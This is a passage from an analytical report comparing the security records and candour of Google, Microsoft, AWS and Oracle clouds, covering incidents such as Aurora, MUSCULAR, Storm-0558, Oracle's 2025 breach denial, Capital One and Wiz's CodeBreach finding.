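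Google was open about Aurora by the standards of the time. Most of the other companies never acknowledged being attacked, and the Board notes that only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Walker (2022), in a speech as Google's president of global affairs, called openness the first lasting lesson of the attack. But the public learned of the two most serious reported losses, the login code and the surveillance records, from anonymous sources. Secrecy rules may have prevented Google from discussing the surveillance orders, but they don't explain why it didn't disclose the loss of the login code.

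### MUSCULAR

The next known intruders were the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. On 30 October 2013, Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the Washington Post that the two agencies were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, under a programme code-named MUSCULAR. Their report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

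Google keeps copies of users' data in several data centres and constantly sends updates between them over fibre-optic cables. Google encrypted users' connections to its servers, but those servers removed the encryption, and the data then crossed the internal links unencrypted. One NSA slide had a hand-drawn sketch of this, with an arrow and a smiley face marking where the encryption ended. The agencies collected the traffic outside the United States, with help from a telecommunications company that the Post did not name. GCHQ stored three to five days of traffic at a time, and the NSA's software decoded the companies' internal data formats and picked out what analysts wanted. According to an NSA document, the agency's headquarters received about 181 million records in 30 days.

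The NSA denied using this kind of collection to get around the limits in American surveillance law. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged and had not given any government access to its links.

The Post had reported in September 2013 that Google approved a project in 2012 to encrypt those links and sped it up in June 2013, after the first Snowden stories. In March 2014, Google said it now encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. The company had therefore known about the weakness before it read about MUSCULAR, but had been slow to fix it.

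A government can also get data by demanding it from the provider, and encryption does not prevent this. Gellman and Poitras (2013), in *Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*, had revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine American internet companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers, but they must obey valid legal orders. Even a very secure provider therefore gives only partial protection to a customer who fears the provider's own government.

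### What Google rebuilt

Walker described Google's security in 2009 as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". The perimeter was hard to breach, but anyone who got past it had wide access inside. Google has since made several changes to this design. Not all of them were responses to Aurora, since Google had started work in 2007 on ALTS, the system that now protects much of its internal traffic.

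The intruders of 2009 apparently got from China to California because a computer on Google's network could reach many others on it. Google responded with BeyondCorp, under which being on the company network gives no access to anything, so Google treats a laptop at headquarters the same as one in a café. When an employee requests an internal application, a gateway checks the employee's identity, whether Google's inventory lists the device, and whether the device meets security standards, such as having recent updates. It then applies that application's own rules. The industry calls this design "zero trust". An intruder who controls an approved laptop while its owner is logged in can still do whatever the owner can do, so BeyondCorp does more to limit how far a break-in spreads than to prevent the first one.

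Hardware security keys protect logins from phishing. An employee plugs in or taps a small device that holds a different secret for each website. The website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs both. If an impostor's site passes on the real site's challenge, the signed address is wrong and the real site rejects the login. A six-digit code lacks this protection because the victim can be tricked into typing it on the impostor's page. Security keys block phishing, an easier method that the Aurora attackers would probably have tried next, but they would not have stopped the first step of Aurora, which used a browser flaw and needed no password.

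The Aurora group's interest in login code and cookie keys suggested that it wanted to forge logins. According to the Board, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens, which its services accept only if a database shows that Google issued them. Someone who had stolen both the source code and the signing key would still have to get a false entry into that database. Google can also cancel a token immediately by marking its record. However, every check depends on the database, so it has to be fast and available worldwide. If it fails, nobody can get in, which is presumably one reason the Board wrote "as much as possible".

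Google shortened how long its remaining stateless tokens are valid, and it replaces its signing keys automatically where it can. If a provider replaces a key every 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief has a working key for 15 days on average, or longer if they can also steal the replacement.

Encrypting the links between data centres directly counters the interception done under MUSCULAR. ALTS goes further by requiring programs to prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything. An intruder on an internal machine then cannot read passing traffic or pose as another service just by sending requests from inside the network.

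Google also restricts which programs may run on its servers, which would make it harder to plant the kind of back door that experts feared in 2010. A check called Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the software that assigns programs to Google's machines) can refuse a program unless Google's own build system made it from code that a second person had reviewed. An intruder using only one engineer's account should therefore not be able to put an altered login program into production. But the reviewer can miss a well-hidden flaw, and the check doesn't stop anyone from reading the code.

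Google protects the layer below the software with Titan, a security chip that it designed for its own servers and announced in 2017. Titan verifies a server's start-up software before it runs and gives the server an identity that other systems can check. This is meant to catch tampering with the hardware or the start-up code, which can survive even if engineers erase the disk and reinstall everything. Nobody has reported that the Aurora intruders tampered with Google's hardware or start-up code.

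### Evidence that the new design works

The best figures concern security keys, which Google began to require in early 2017. In July 2018 Krebs on Security reported Google's statement that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since then. Google specifically claimed no "reported or confirmed" account takeovers.

The significance of this result depends on how often phishing had succeeded before, and Google did not publish that figure. Suppose phishing had previously caught one employee in 10,000 each year, which seems low for such a heavily targeted company. Google would then have expected around 13 cases over about a year and a half, and zero would be very unlikely to be luck. Some takeovers may have gone unnoticed, but phishers usually use an account once they have it.

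Other evidence also supports the use of security keys. In 2019 Google and two American universities studied attempts to hijack ordinary users' accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks and prompts on a phone stopped 90 per cent, while no user who relied only on security keys fell victim. In 2022 attackers sent fake login pages to staff at Cloudflare and at Twilio, a communications company. They breached Twilio. At Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not get in without the hardware keys that the company requires.

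Nearly all the evidence about the rest of the redesign comes from Google, including what the Board reports about the identity system. Google has published a good deal about BeyondCorp, ALTS and Titan, so experts can judge whether the designs make sense, but they can't see from outside how many of Google's systems follow them or how many exceptions there are. Google also has a financial interest in the comparison with Microsoft. A Google sales paper for Workspace, the company's email and office software, uses the Board's report on Microsoft to present Workspace as a safer alternative.

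Outside researchers have occasionally tested how well Google detects intruders. Its security team noticed when Wiz took over a machine in Cloud SQL, but *Rain* describes months of side-channel experiments that Google's monitoring missed.

No state is publicly known to have repeated Aurora against Google. Since hostile governments have surely kept trying, this is some evidence that the redesign helped. The evidence would be stronger if Google had always caught such intruders itself. Google caught the Aurora group within weeks at most, if the account of a short raid in December is right, but a leak from the NSA revealed the details of MUSCULAR.

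### An engineer who already had access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

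According to the original indictment, from March 2024, Ding pasted material into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Google noticed some later uploads at the start of December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a company's chief executive. By then the first uploads were about 19 months old.

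A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

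On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding also received two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

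Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used", transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That may well have helped him at sentencing, but it offers little reassurance about Google's controls. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding took some of Google's most valuable technical secrets and kept them for well over a year before anyone there noticed. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service would presumably be better organized.

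BeyondCorp and security keys check that an authorized person is using an authorized device. Ding was authorized, so his theft was not a failure of either. Stopping him would have required tighter limits on which documents an engineer can open, or better monitoring of what leaves the network. Such monitoring should be easier for model weights than for documents. Two thousand pages might take up ten megabytes, while a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight is 100,000 times larger and would be much harder to hide among ordinary uploads. A lenient sentence, however, may do little to deter other employees.

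### The database at Salesforce

In June 2025 criminals stole data from a Google database hosted by Salesforce, a company that runs customer databases for others. The database held contact details and sales notes for small and medium-sized businesses. That same month, Google's threat analysts had published a warning about a group they call UNC6040, which phoned companies' employees and pretended to be technical support. The callers persuaded employees to approve a malicious application, which could then download the company's Salesforce records. In August Google added to the warning that similar activity had affected one of its own databases.

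Google said that the thieves had access briefly and took basic business information, most of it already public, such as company names and contact details. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that the thieves claimed to have taken about 2.55 million records. Both statements can be true, since a large number of records can contain mostly public information.

A security key offers little protection against this method, because the employee logs in properly on the real website and then grants access to the wrong application. Google's encrypted links, code checks and custom chips also could not protect a database on another company's servers. The loss was minor and is weak evidence about how Google protects its cloud customers' files, but it is better evidence that a company's most careful engineering may not extend to all the services its staff use. Some of those services could hold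 passwords or notes that help an attacker get further.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the second half of 2025 describes the same shift in attacks on its customers. Google says that its underlying cloud infrastructure "remains secure", and that attackers are instead exploiting customers' unpatched software and loose firewall rules. Compromised identities played a part in 83 per cent of the compromises it counted, and it names telephone deception and stolen tokens as growing methods. Attackers may have turned to these because Google's own systems have become harder to break into, or simply because deceiving an employee takes less effort.

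## What undetected and undisclosed intrusions do to the record

An intrusion into a cloud provider enters the public record only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. No state is known to have repeated Aurora against Google. That could mean that none succeeded, or that one did and Google missed it or didn't disclose it. The same doubt applies to every flaw that a provider fixed and said nobody had exploited.

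### One customer's alarm

On 15 June 2023 the US State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day an alert they had built, known as Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. It used a Microsoft log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, State's analysts had drawn on three years' experience of unusual mailbox access to work out which applications normally accessed the department's mail, and set the alert to flag anything else. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent. State rated it a moderate event but still investigated and contacted Microsoft.

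Storm-0558 could forge a login, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later imitated the attack with its own tokens and concluded that the group could not read the mail without leaving entries in that log. Microsoft supplied the log only with its premium licences, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The Board also heard that few organisations studied the log in detail.

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion until the State Department contacted it. Investigators also had some luck. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the group's network had forced the group to use cruder servers, which were easier to identify once someone was looking. A better-hidden intrusion might be missing from the record.

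Other victims could not check their logs for earlier access. Microsoft turned on fuller logging for those who lacked it, but it had not collected the earlier data. It first told the Commerce Department that the group had got in on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. Commerce asked for the logs Microsoft's own teams had used so that it could make its own assessment, but received only part of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked the fuller logs.

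Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when the group stole the signing key. The theft became known because the group used the key against a customer with unusually good intrusion detection. If the group stole other secrets and has used them only against less watchful customers, or not at all, there may be no evidence of those thefts.

### Default logging since 2023

About a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that customers on standard licences would get detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other kinds of log data, at no extra cost. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 days to 180. Federal agencies got the additional logs in February 2024, and other customers got them later.

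This was an improvement, because a victim of a similar attack today would probably have the log entries that Commerce lacked. The victim would still have to review them, which is hard for a small organisation. Logging can also fail, as it did in September 2024, when a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software left some customers with gaps of more than two weeks in their security logs.

The Board wanted a minimum standard under which every provider would log all access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider itself. Providers would keep the entries for at least six months and let customers see them at no extra charge. The logs would give customers some evidence of the provider's good faith, although the provider would still be writing them.

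Some important systems still had no such log two years later. *One Token to rule them all* notes that in 2025 Microsoft's log of requests to Azure AD Graph, the old directory interface, was still in a very limited preview.

### An explanation Microsoft knew was wrong

Microsoft announced on 6 September 2023 that its technical investigation was complete and that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence of any dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but left its public explanation unchanged.

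The Board repeatedly asked Microsoft when it would correct the post. Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose "attorney-client privileged information", and that it would reconsider the post once the investigation was complete. Early in the review, it had also called the errors "not material". On 5 March 2024, Microsoft promised an update in the near future, and it published one a week later. The Board finished its report eight days after that.

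Microsoft could have withdrawn its old theory in a sentence, even if it had some reason to wait for a better one before publishing again. The Board's objection to "not material" is also convincing, because customers who know the cause is unknown may move their most sensitive files elsewhere, or at least watch them more closely, whereas they will think the leak is closed if they believe the provider has found it. Microsoft's customers had to make that choice on a false premise for six months, and it could have been much longer without the Board's questions.

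Victims can mistake even a prompt and accurate notice for a scam. Microsoft told people by text message, email and pop-up that Storm-0558 had read their mail, and some dismissed the messages as spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed his password directly. He learned what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI then decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

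### Oracle's denial

In March 2025 someone using the name rose87168 offered to sell six million records supposedly taken from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle told the news site BleepingComputer that there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud" and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data. But the seller had placed a text file on an Oracle login server, and several companies confirmed to BleepingComputer that samples of their data were genuine.

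In early April, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had begun telling some customers privately that an intruder had taken old login credentials. Oracle then wrote to customers more widely, saying that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud, had not been breached and that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers" that were never part of OCI. It also said the passwords on those servers were encrypted or hashed (scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse), so the hacker could not have used them to enter customers' systems.

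The two statements are consistent if "Oracle Cloud" means only OCI. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called this wordplay because the servers belonged to an older service that Oracle had also sold as Oracle Cloud before renaming it Oracle Cloud Classic. Oracle may be right that the practical harm was small. But customers who read the March denial would reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to check, and some of them had data in the stolen set. CISA published advice on resetting passwords and replacing credentials stored in scripts in mid-April, almost four weeks after the denial.

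Oracle's behaviour seems worse than Microsoft's on this point. Microsoft confirmed the intrusion but was wrong about its cause, whereas Oracle's first statement left customers believing that no intrusion had happened. In both cases, outsiders already had evidence they could use to dispute the company's account. When the provider holds all of the evidence, a narrowly worded denial is likely to go unchallenged.

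### Public numbers for cloud flaws

The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Large software makers, including Microsoft, assign the numbers for their own products. With ordinary software, customers use the number to identify what to patch. When a provider repairs its own cloud, customers have nothing to install, and the Board found that providers do not always assign a number.

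Customers can still use a CVE number to learn that they were exposed and may need to check their logs or replace their secrets. Over time, they can also use the numbers to see how often a provider makes serious mistakes. The Board asked providers to assign a number to every flaw. In June 2024 Microsoft promised numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything, and Google Cloud made a similar promise that November.

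Microsoft has issued CVE numbers inconsistently since then. It issued one for the actor-token flaw, but seven weeks after the fix, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-53792* records another for a faulty permission check in the Azure Portal. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure App Services Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists no CVE number for a third flaw that Microsoft fixed, but that flaw's severity score of 5.3 out of 10 was too low for Microsoft's promise to cover it.

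The flaw in Azure API Management is harder to excuse, because attackers used it in November 2026 to reach customers' secrets. ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026) notes that on 24 November, five days after the repair, Microsoft had still published no number. According to Antoniuk, Microsoft published guidance on 21 November about replacing credentials, but it neither explicitly acknowledged the flaw nor mentioned the attacks in Norway. Microsoft did not say how many customers were exposed, and Norway's security authority said it was unclear how much attackers had used the flaw in the past.

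A provider can also decide that a reported flaw is not a vulnerability. In March 2026 the researcher Justin O'Leary reported a problem in Azure's backup service for container clusters. He said that someone with the limited "Backup Contributor" role could become an administrator of the whole cluster. According to Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rejected the report on 13 April because it believed an attacker would already need administrator access. O'Leary replied that an attacker could use the flaw to gain that access without already having it.

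He took the dispute to the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that mediates between researchers and companies. According to a summary on daily.dev, the center confirmed the flaw but could not assign it a CVE number, because the rules give Microsoft the final decision on its own products. O'Leary (2026), in *MS Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup*, reports that his attack had stopped working by 12 May, although Microsoft had issued no advisory and told no customers. Sharma (2026), in *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*, reports that Microsoft told BleepingComputer the behaviour was expected and that it had made no product changes.

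O'Leary also found new permission checks in the service, so something had evidently changed. A change elsewhere in Azure could have blocked the attack as a side effect, which would make both accounts roughly true. But the center's confirmation supports O'Leary's account, and outsiders cannot inspect the service to settle the matter. The flaw mattered mostly inside a single organisation, where it could have let a junior employee or an intruder gain control of a cluster. Organisations that had assigned the backup role had good reason to want to know about the flaw.

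### How much "no evidence" is worth

Providers usually close an incident by saying they found no evidence of abuse. For example, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that "no exploitation has been observed" for a maximum-severity flaw in a service for building AI applications. Such statements are reassuring only to the extent that abuse would have left a trace.

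Suppose attackers exploited 100 of 2,000 flaws, or 5 per cent, before the provider repaired them. If half of all exploitation leaves no trace, the provider will find evidence for 50 flaws and report "no evidence" for the other 1,950. Attackers exploited 50 of those 1,950, or about 2.6 per cent, so a report of "no evidence" cuts the probability that a flaw was exploited roughly in half. If 95 per cent of exploitation leaves no trace, the provider will report "no evidence" for 1,995 flaws, of which attackers exploited 95, or about 4.8 per cent, and customers learn almost nothing from the report.

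More generally, let p be the probability of exploitation before the search and m the share of exploitation that the search would miss. If the provider never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

| Probability before the search | If 10% leaves no trace | If 50% leaves no trace | If 95% leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
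| 30% | 4% | 18% | 29% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows the true starting probability for a typical cloud flaw. It should be higher for a flaw that is easy to find, valuable to spies and open for years.

Short log retention raises m, the chance that a search misses a real intrusion, even if the logs are perfect. Suppose a flaw was open for two years and the provider keeps six months of logs. A brief intrusion at a random moment in those two years has a 75 per cent chance of predating the logs, so a clean search lowers a 5 per cent probability of intrusion only to 3.8 per cent. AWS says its AppSync search avoided this problem by going back to the launch of the service.

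The chance of hidden exploitation also grows with the number of flaws, so a long list of flaws with no known victims is less reassuring than any single entry suggests. If twenty flaws each have a 2.6 per cent chance of hidden exploitation, and the chances are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that attackers exploited at least one. With a starting probability of 1 per cent per flaw instead of 5, the combined chance falls to about 10 per cent.

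The actor-token flaw let an outsider pose as an administrator in other organisations' tenants. Microsoft said it had found no abuse in its own telemetry. A forged request combined a token from one tenant with a user from another. If Microsoft's servers recorded both, a search for mismatches would catch nearly all abuse within the period the records cover, and m would be small. If they did not, an attacker who only read the directory might have copied security policies, staff details and some keys for encrypted laptops without leaving a trace. Microsoft has not published enough about its telemetry for outsiders to tell whether its servers recorded both.

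Customers could check for some misuse themselves. When an attacker used the tokens to change something, the audit log usually showed a real administrator's address next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema and two colleagues wrote a search for this combination, which Mollema published two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw. By then, an organisation that kept its audit logs for only 30 days would have had no entries from before the fix.

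### Who investigates

The government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025 and ended their unfinished review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the government said the dismissals were meant to cut costs. The Board's seats were still empty in late 2026, although the order that created it remains in force.

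Interest in a successor grew that November, when outages hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several banks and the National Security Agency within six days. Officials did not link any of the outages to hackers. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called the institutions' explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate, and asked for an independent body to examine them.

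The review of the Microsoft theft is the best argument for such a body. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the review with uncovering serious errors that Microsoft had not disclosed and with prompting Satya Nadella's instruction to put security first. Greene is not neutral, since he advised the Board's chair during that review and had led the team that drafted the order creating the Board. But the record supports his first claim. The public learned from the Board that Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage, and the Board's questions came before Microsoft corrected its September explanation.

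Critics of the old Board object mainly to its structure. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told the department that nothing held members accountable for conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because most people who understand clouds have worked for companies that sell or secure them. Greene acknowledges that members often had to recuse themselves, and suggests adding temporary voting members for particular cases.

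An investigator can also make companies less willing to share information. During the response to Salt Typhoon, some victims feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the Board. Greene spent months assuring them that it would not. He regards the Board's closeness to CISA as perhaps the biggest mistake in the Board's design. He also warns that starting a review while intruders are still inside a network distracts the people trying to remove them.

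The old Board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated anyway, but a company with more to hide might refuse. Greene wants the Board to have a limited power to demand evidence, with approval from outside officials. That power would make companies more cautious about what they write down, but without it, the providers with the worst records could avoid examination.

In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November on one proposed successor, a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres, would set it up inside CISA, though Greene advises against putting it there. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with subpoena power. His design addresses more of the objections, but the ROOT CAUSE Act has support from both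 parties. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

Either board would help mostly with incidents someone had already noticed. It could establish what a provider knew and when, and publish which logs existed, so outsiders could judge what a provider's claim of "no evidence" meant. Finding unnoticed intrusions would require the power to search a provider's systems without waiting for an incident, a power the old Board never had.

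## Comparing the records of AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle

Some security specialists regard Azure's record as the worst of the large clouds. They may be right, but a list of incidents alone can't establish that. Comparing providers fairly means counting only faults in the parts they secure, and giving more weight to a flaw that exposed thousands of customers than to one that exposed a single researcher's test account. It also means adjusting for how much each provider runs and how hard people have looked for its mistakes.

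Ranking providers by their customers' mistakes gives different results depending on how the mistakes are counted. Intruder, a security company, found that 76 per cent of AWS accounts had at least one service exposed to the internet, against 64 per cent at Azure and 8 per cent at Google Cloud. CyCognito's *And the Cloud Goes Wild* counts individual assets instead of accounts and gets the reverse order, with issues on 15 per cent of assets at AWS, 27 per cent at Azure and 38 per cent at Google. A larger account is more likely to contain at least one mistake, so Intruder's figures may partly reflect the size of AWS customers' accounts. Neither count measures how well a provider protects its own systems, though a provider's default settings affect how many mistakes its customers make.

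### Capital One and the problem of fault

In 2019 Paige Thompson copied personal data on about 106 million customers and applicants of Capital One, an American bank that rented servers from AWS. She had been an AWS engineer in 2015 and 2016 but no longer worked there.

Each AWS virtual machine can query a "metadata service" for facts about itself, including temporary credentials that carry the permissions the customer has given it. Only software on the machine can reach the service. Capital One had misconfigured its web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. Thompson could make the firewall send requests of her choosing, so she had it fetch credentials from the metadata service and used them to copy the bank's files. Specialists call this attack server-side request forgery, and it made the firewall a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own permissions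 for an attacker.

In KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), Amazon said it was inaccurate to blame its metadata service "in any way". Capital One had misconfigured the firewall and had probably given it wider permissions than it needed. The OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. Because the OCC supervises banks, the fine does not show that Amazon was blameless.

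Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Google had included mandatory protection against such forgeries since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that a researcher had demonstrated the danger at AWS in 2014, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, adds that they attached an email as evidence that Amazon already knew of the danger. AWS called the letter "baseless". Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden that the forgery was "not the primary factor", because an intruder past the firewall with broad permissions could have reached the data in other ways.

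Schmidt's argument has some force, but AWS then showed that it could have made the attack much harder. In November 2019, it announced a new version of the metadata service in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. To use the new version, software must first send an unusual type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The service replies with a session token that the software must include in every later request, and by default that reply cannot travel beyond the machine. AWS left the old version on by default and called it "fully secure" in the same announcement. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* notes that customers were slow to adopt the new one.

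Capital One was mostly at fault, but AWS deserves some blame for an unsafe default that its competitors had already dealt with. Prosecutors said Thompson had also taken data from more than 30 other companies. If she exploited similar mistakes each time, that suggests AWS's product was too easy to misconfigure. A specialist interviewed by KrebsOnSecurity said using AWS required knowledge that was "hard to learn and hard to get right". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reports that in September 2020 a federal court let consumers' claims against both Amazon and Capital One proceed, though this meant only that the claims were arguable. A comparison of providers should count the Capital One breach as evidence about the safety of AWS's defaults, not as a compromise of AWS's own systems.

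Microsoft bears more of the blame in one Azure case. According to Wiz's *Security industry call to action*, when customers turned on certain Azure services, Microsoft silently installed a helper program called OMI on their virtual machines. In 2021 Wiz found four flaws in OMI, which it named OMIGOD, and attackers exploited them widely that autumn. Customers could hardly update a program they did not know they had. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Cross-Tenant Isolation & Provider-Side Vulnerabilities* describes this as a gap in shared responsibility, with neither side clearly in charge of the fix.

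### CodeBreach

The AWS flaw with perhaps the widest potential reach was in how the company built its own software. AWS publishes a toolkit that lets JavaScript programs use its services. The code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change, and an AWS service called CodeBuild automatically builds and tests proposals. Building a proposal runs the proposer's code on a machine that also holds a credential for the repository, so AWS had a filter that was supposed to start builds only for approved people, identified by their GitHub ID numbers.

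Wiz's *CodeBreach* explains that the filter accepted any ID that contained an approved number, when it should have required an exact match. GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, at roughly 200,000 a day, so a new ID containing a particular six-digit number comes up about every five days. The researchers waited until one was due, registered 200 automated accounts at once and obtained an ID that the filter accepted. They then proposed a genuine improvement with their own code hidden in it. When the build ran that code, they obtained the credential of the account that releases the toolkit and used it to make themselves administrators of the repository.

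Wiz estimates that 66 per cent of cloud environments contain the toolkit. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it, so malicious code in a new release might have been able to act on behalf of anyone who logged in. Wiz stopped there and reported the flaw, so nobody knows whether AWS would have caught an altered toolkit before it reached the Console.

AWS closed the route within two days of the report on 25 August 2025, and both companies published their accounts in January 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to "project-specific misconfigurations" in four repositories, not to CodeBuild itself. AWS drew much the same distinction between its products and how customers configure them after the Capital One breach, but this time AWS had misconfigured its own product. The company says it checked its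 other public repositories for the same mistake and found from its logs that nobody else had used the route.

A real attacker had got into AWS's repositories a month earlier, in July 2025. According to Wiz, the attacker exploited a badly configured CodeBuild project to insert malicious code into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Users downloaded the code, and it ran on their machines but failed because of a typing error. AWS (2025) says that an attacker using this technique took access tokens for two of its repositories. AWS responded by protecting credentials in the memory of its build machines but overlooked one program, and Wiz's researchers took their credential from that program in August. Microsoft's first repair to Cosmos DB was similarly incomplete. AWS later went further by letting customers require a trusted person to approve a proposed code change before it is built.

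### The four records side by side

The table leaves out incidents that were mainly customers' mistakes.

| Provider | Known state or criminal compromises of its own systems | Worst cross-tenant flaws | Time to repair | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Tokens for two code repositories (2025) | Glue (2021) and AppSync (2022); CodeBreach (2025) might have reached customers through the Console | Days for all three | Publishes many bulletins; denied any fault over Capital One |
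| Google | Aurora (2009); MUSCULAR (by 2013); an engineer's theft (2022–23); a contact database at Salesforce (2025) | Looker Studio (2025); the *Rain* attack on older servers (2025); possibly Januscape (2026) | Under three weeks from the public Januscape fix to the announcement of server patches | Disclosed Aurora within weeks, but not the reported loss of its login code |
| Microsoft | Storm-0558 (2021 and 2023); Midnight Blizzard (2023–24); customers' API Management gateways (2026) | Cosmos DB (2021 and 2025); Entra ID actor tokens (2025) | Days for first fixes; about eight months to remove the Cosmos DB master key | Left a wrong explanation of its key theft standing for six months |
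| Oracle | Old login servers (disclosed in 2025) | AttachMe (2022) | One day for AttachMe | Denied a breach, then admitted a theft from "obsolete" servers |

Microsoft has the worst record on cross-tenant flaws and recent compromises, and Oracle has the worst on candour. But the compromises are hard to compare because the companies run different services. Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard both targeted email, and AWS does not run a major email service for governments. Google does, which makes it a closer match for Microsoft, and its most serious known intrusions are more than a decade old. Oracle has the shortest row, but that may be because the two best-known counts of cloud flaws cover only AWS, Google Cloud and Azure.

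The repair times also over-represent famous cases, which providers have strong reasons to fix quickly. The newsletter Last Week in AWS complained in 2022 that Microsoft sometimes took over a month to give researchers a first response, whereas Google and AWS had treated its author's reports as urgent. It cites FabricScape, an Azure flaw that researchers reported on 30 January 2022 and Microsoft patched on 14 June. The researchers who discovered SynLapse, another Azure flaw from that period, could still get past the separation between customers after patches in March and April.

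Other providers have also been slow to fix flaws. Cirriustech's *How CSPs are failing at shared responsibility* reproduces a list in which high-severity permission flaws reported to AWS and Google in 2019 were still marked "ongoing" in 2023. Microsoft had the longest delay on the list for a critical flaw. A cryptographic weakness in Azure AD B2C, a login service that companies offer to their customers, was reported in March 2021 and remained exploitable until December 2022.

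### Is Azure's record the worst?

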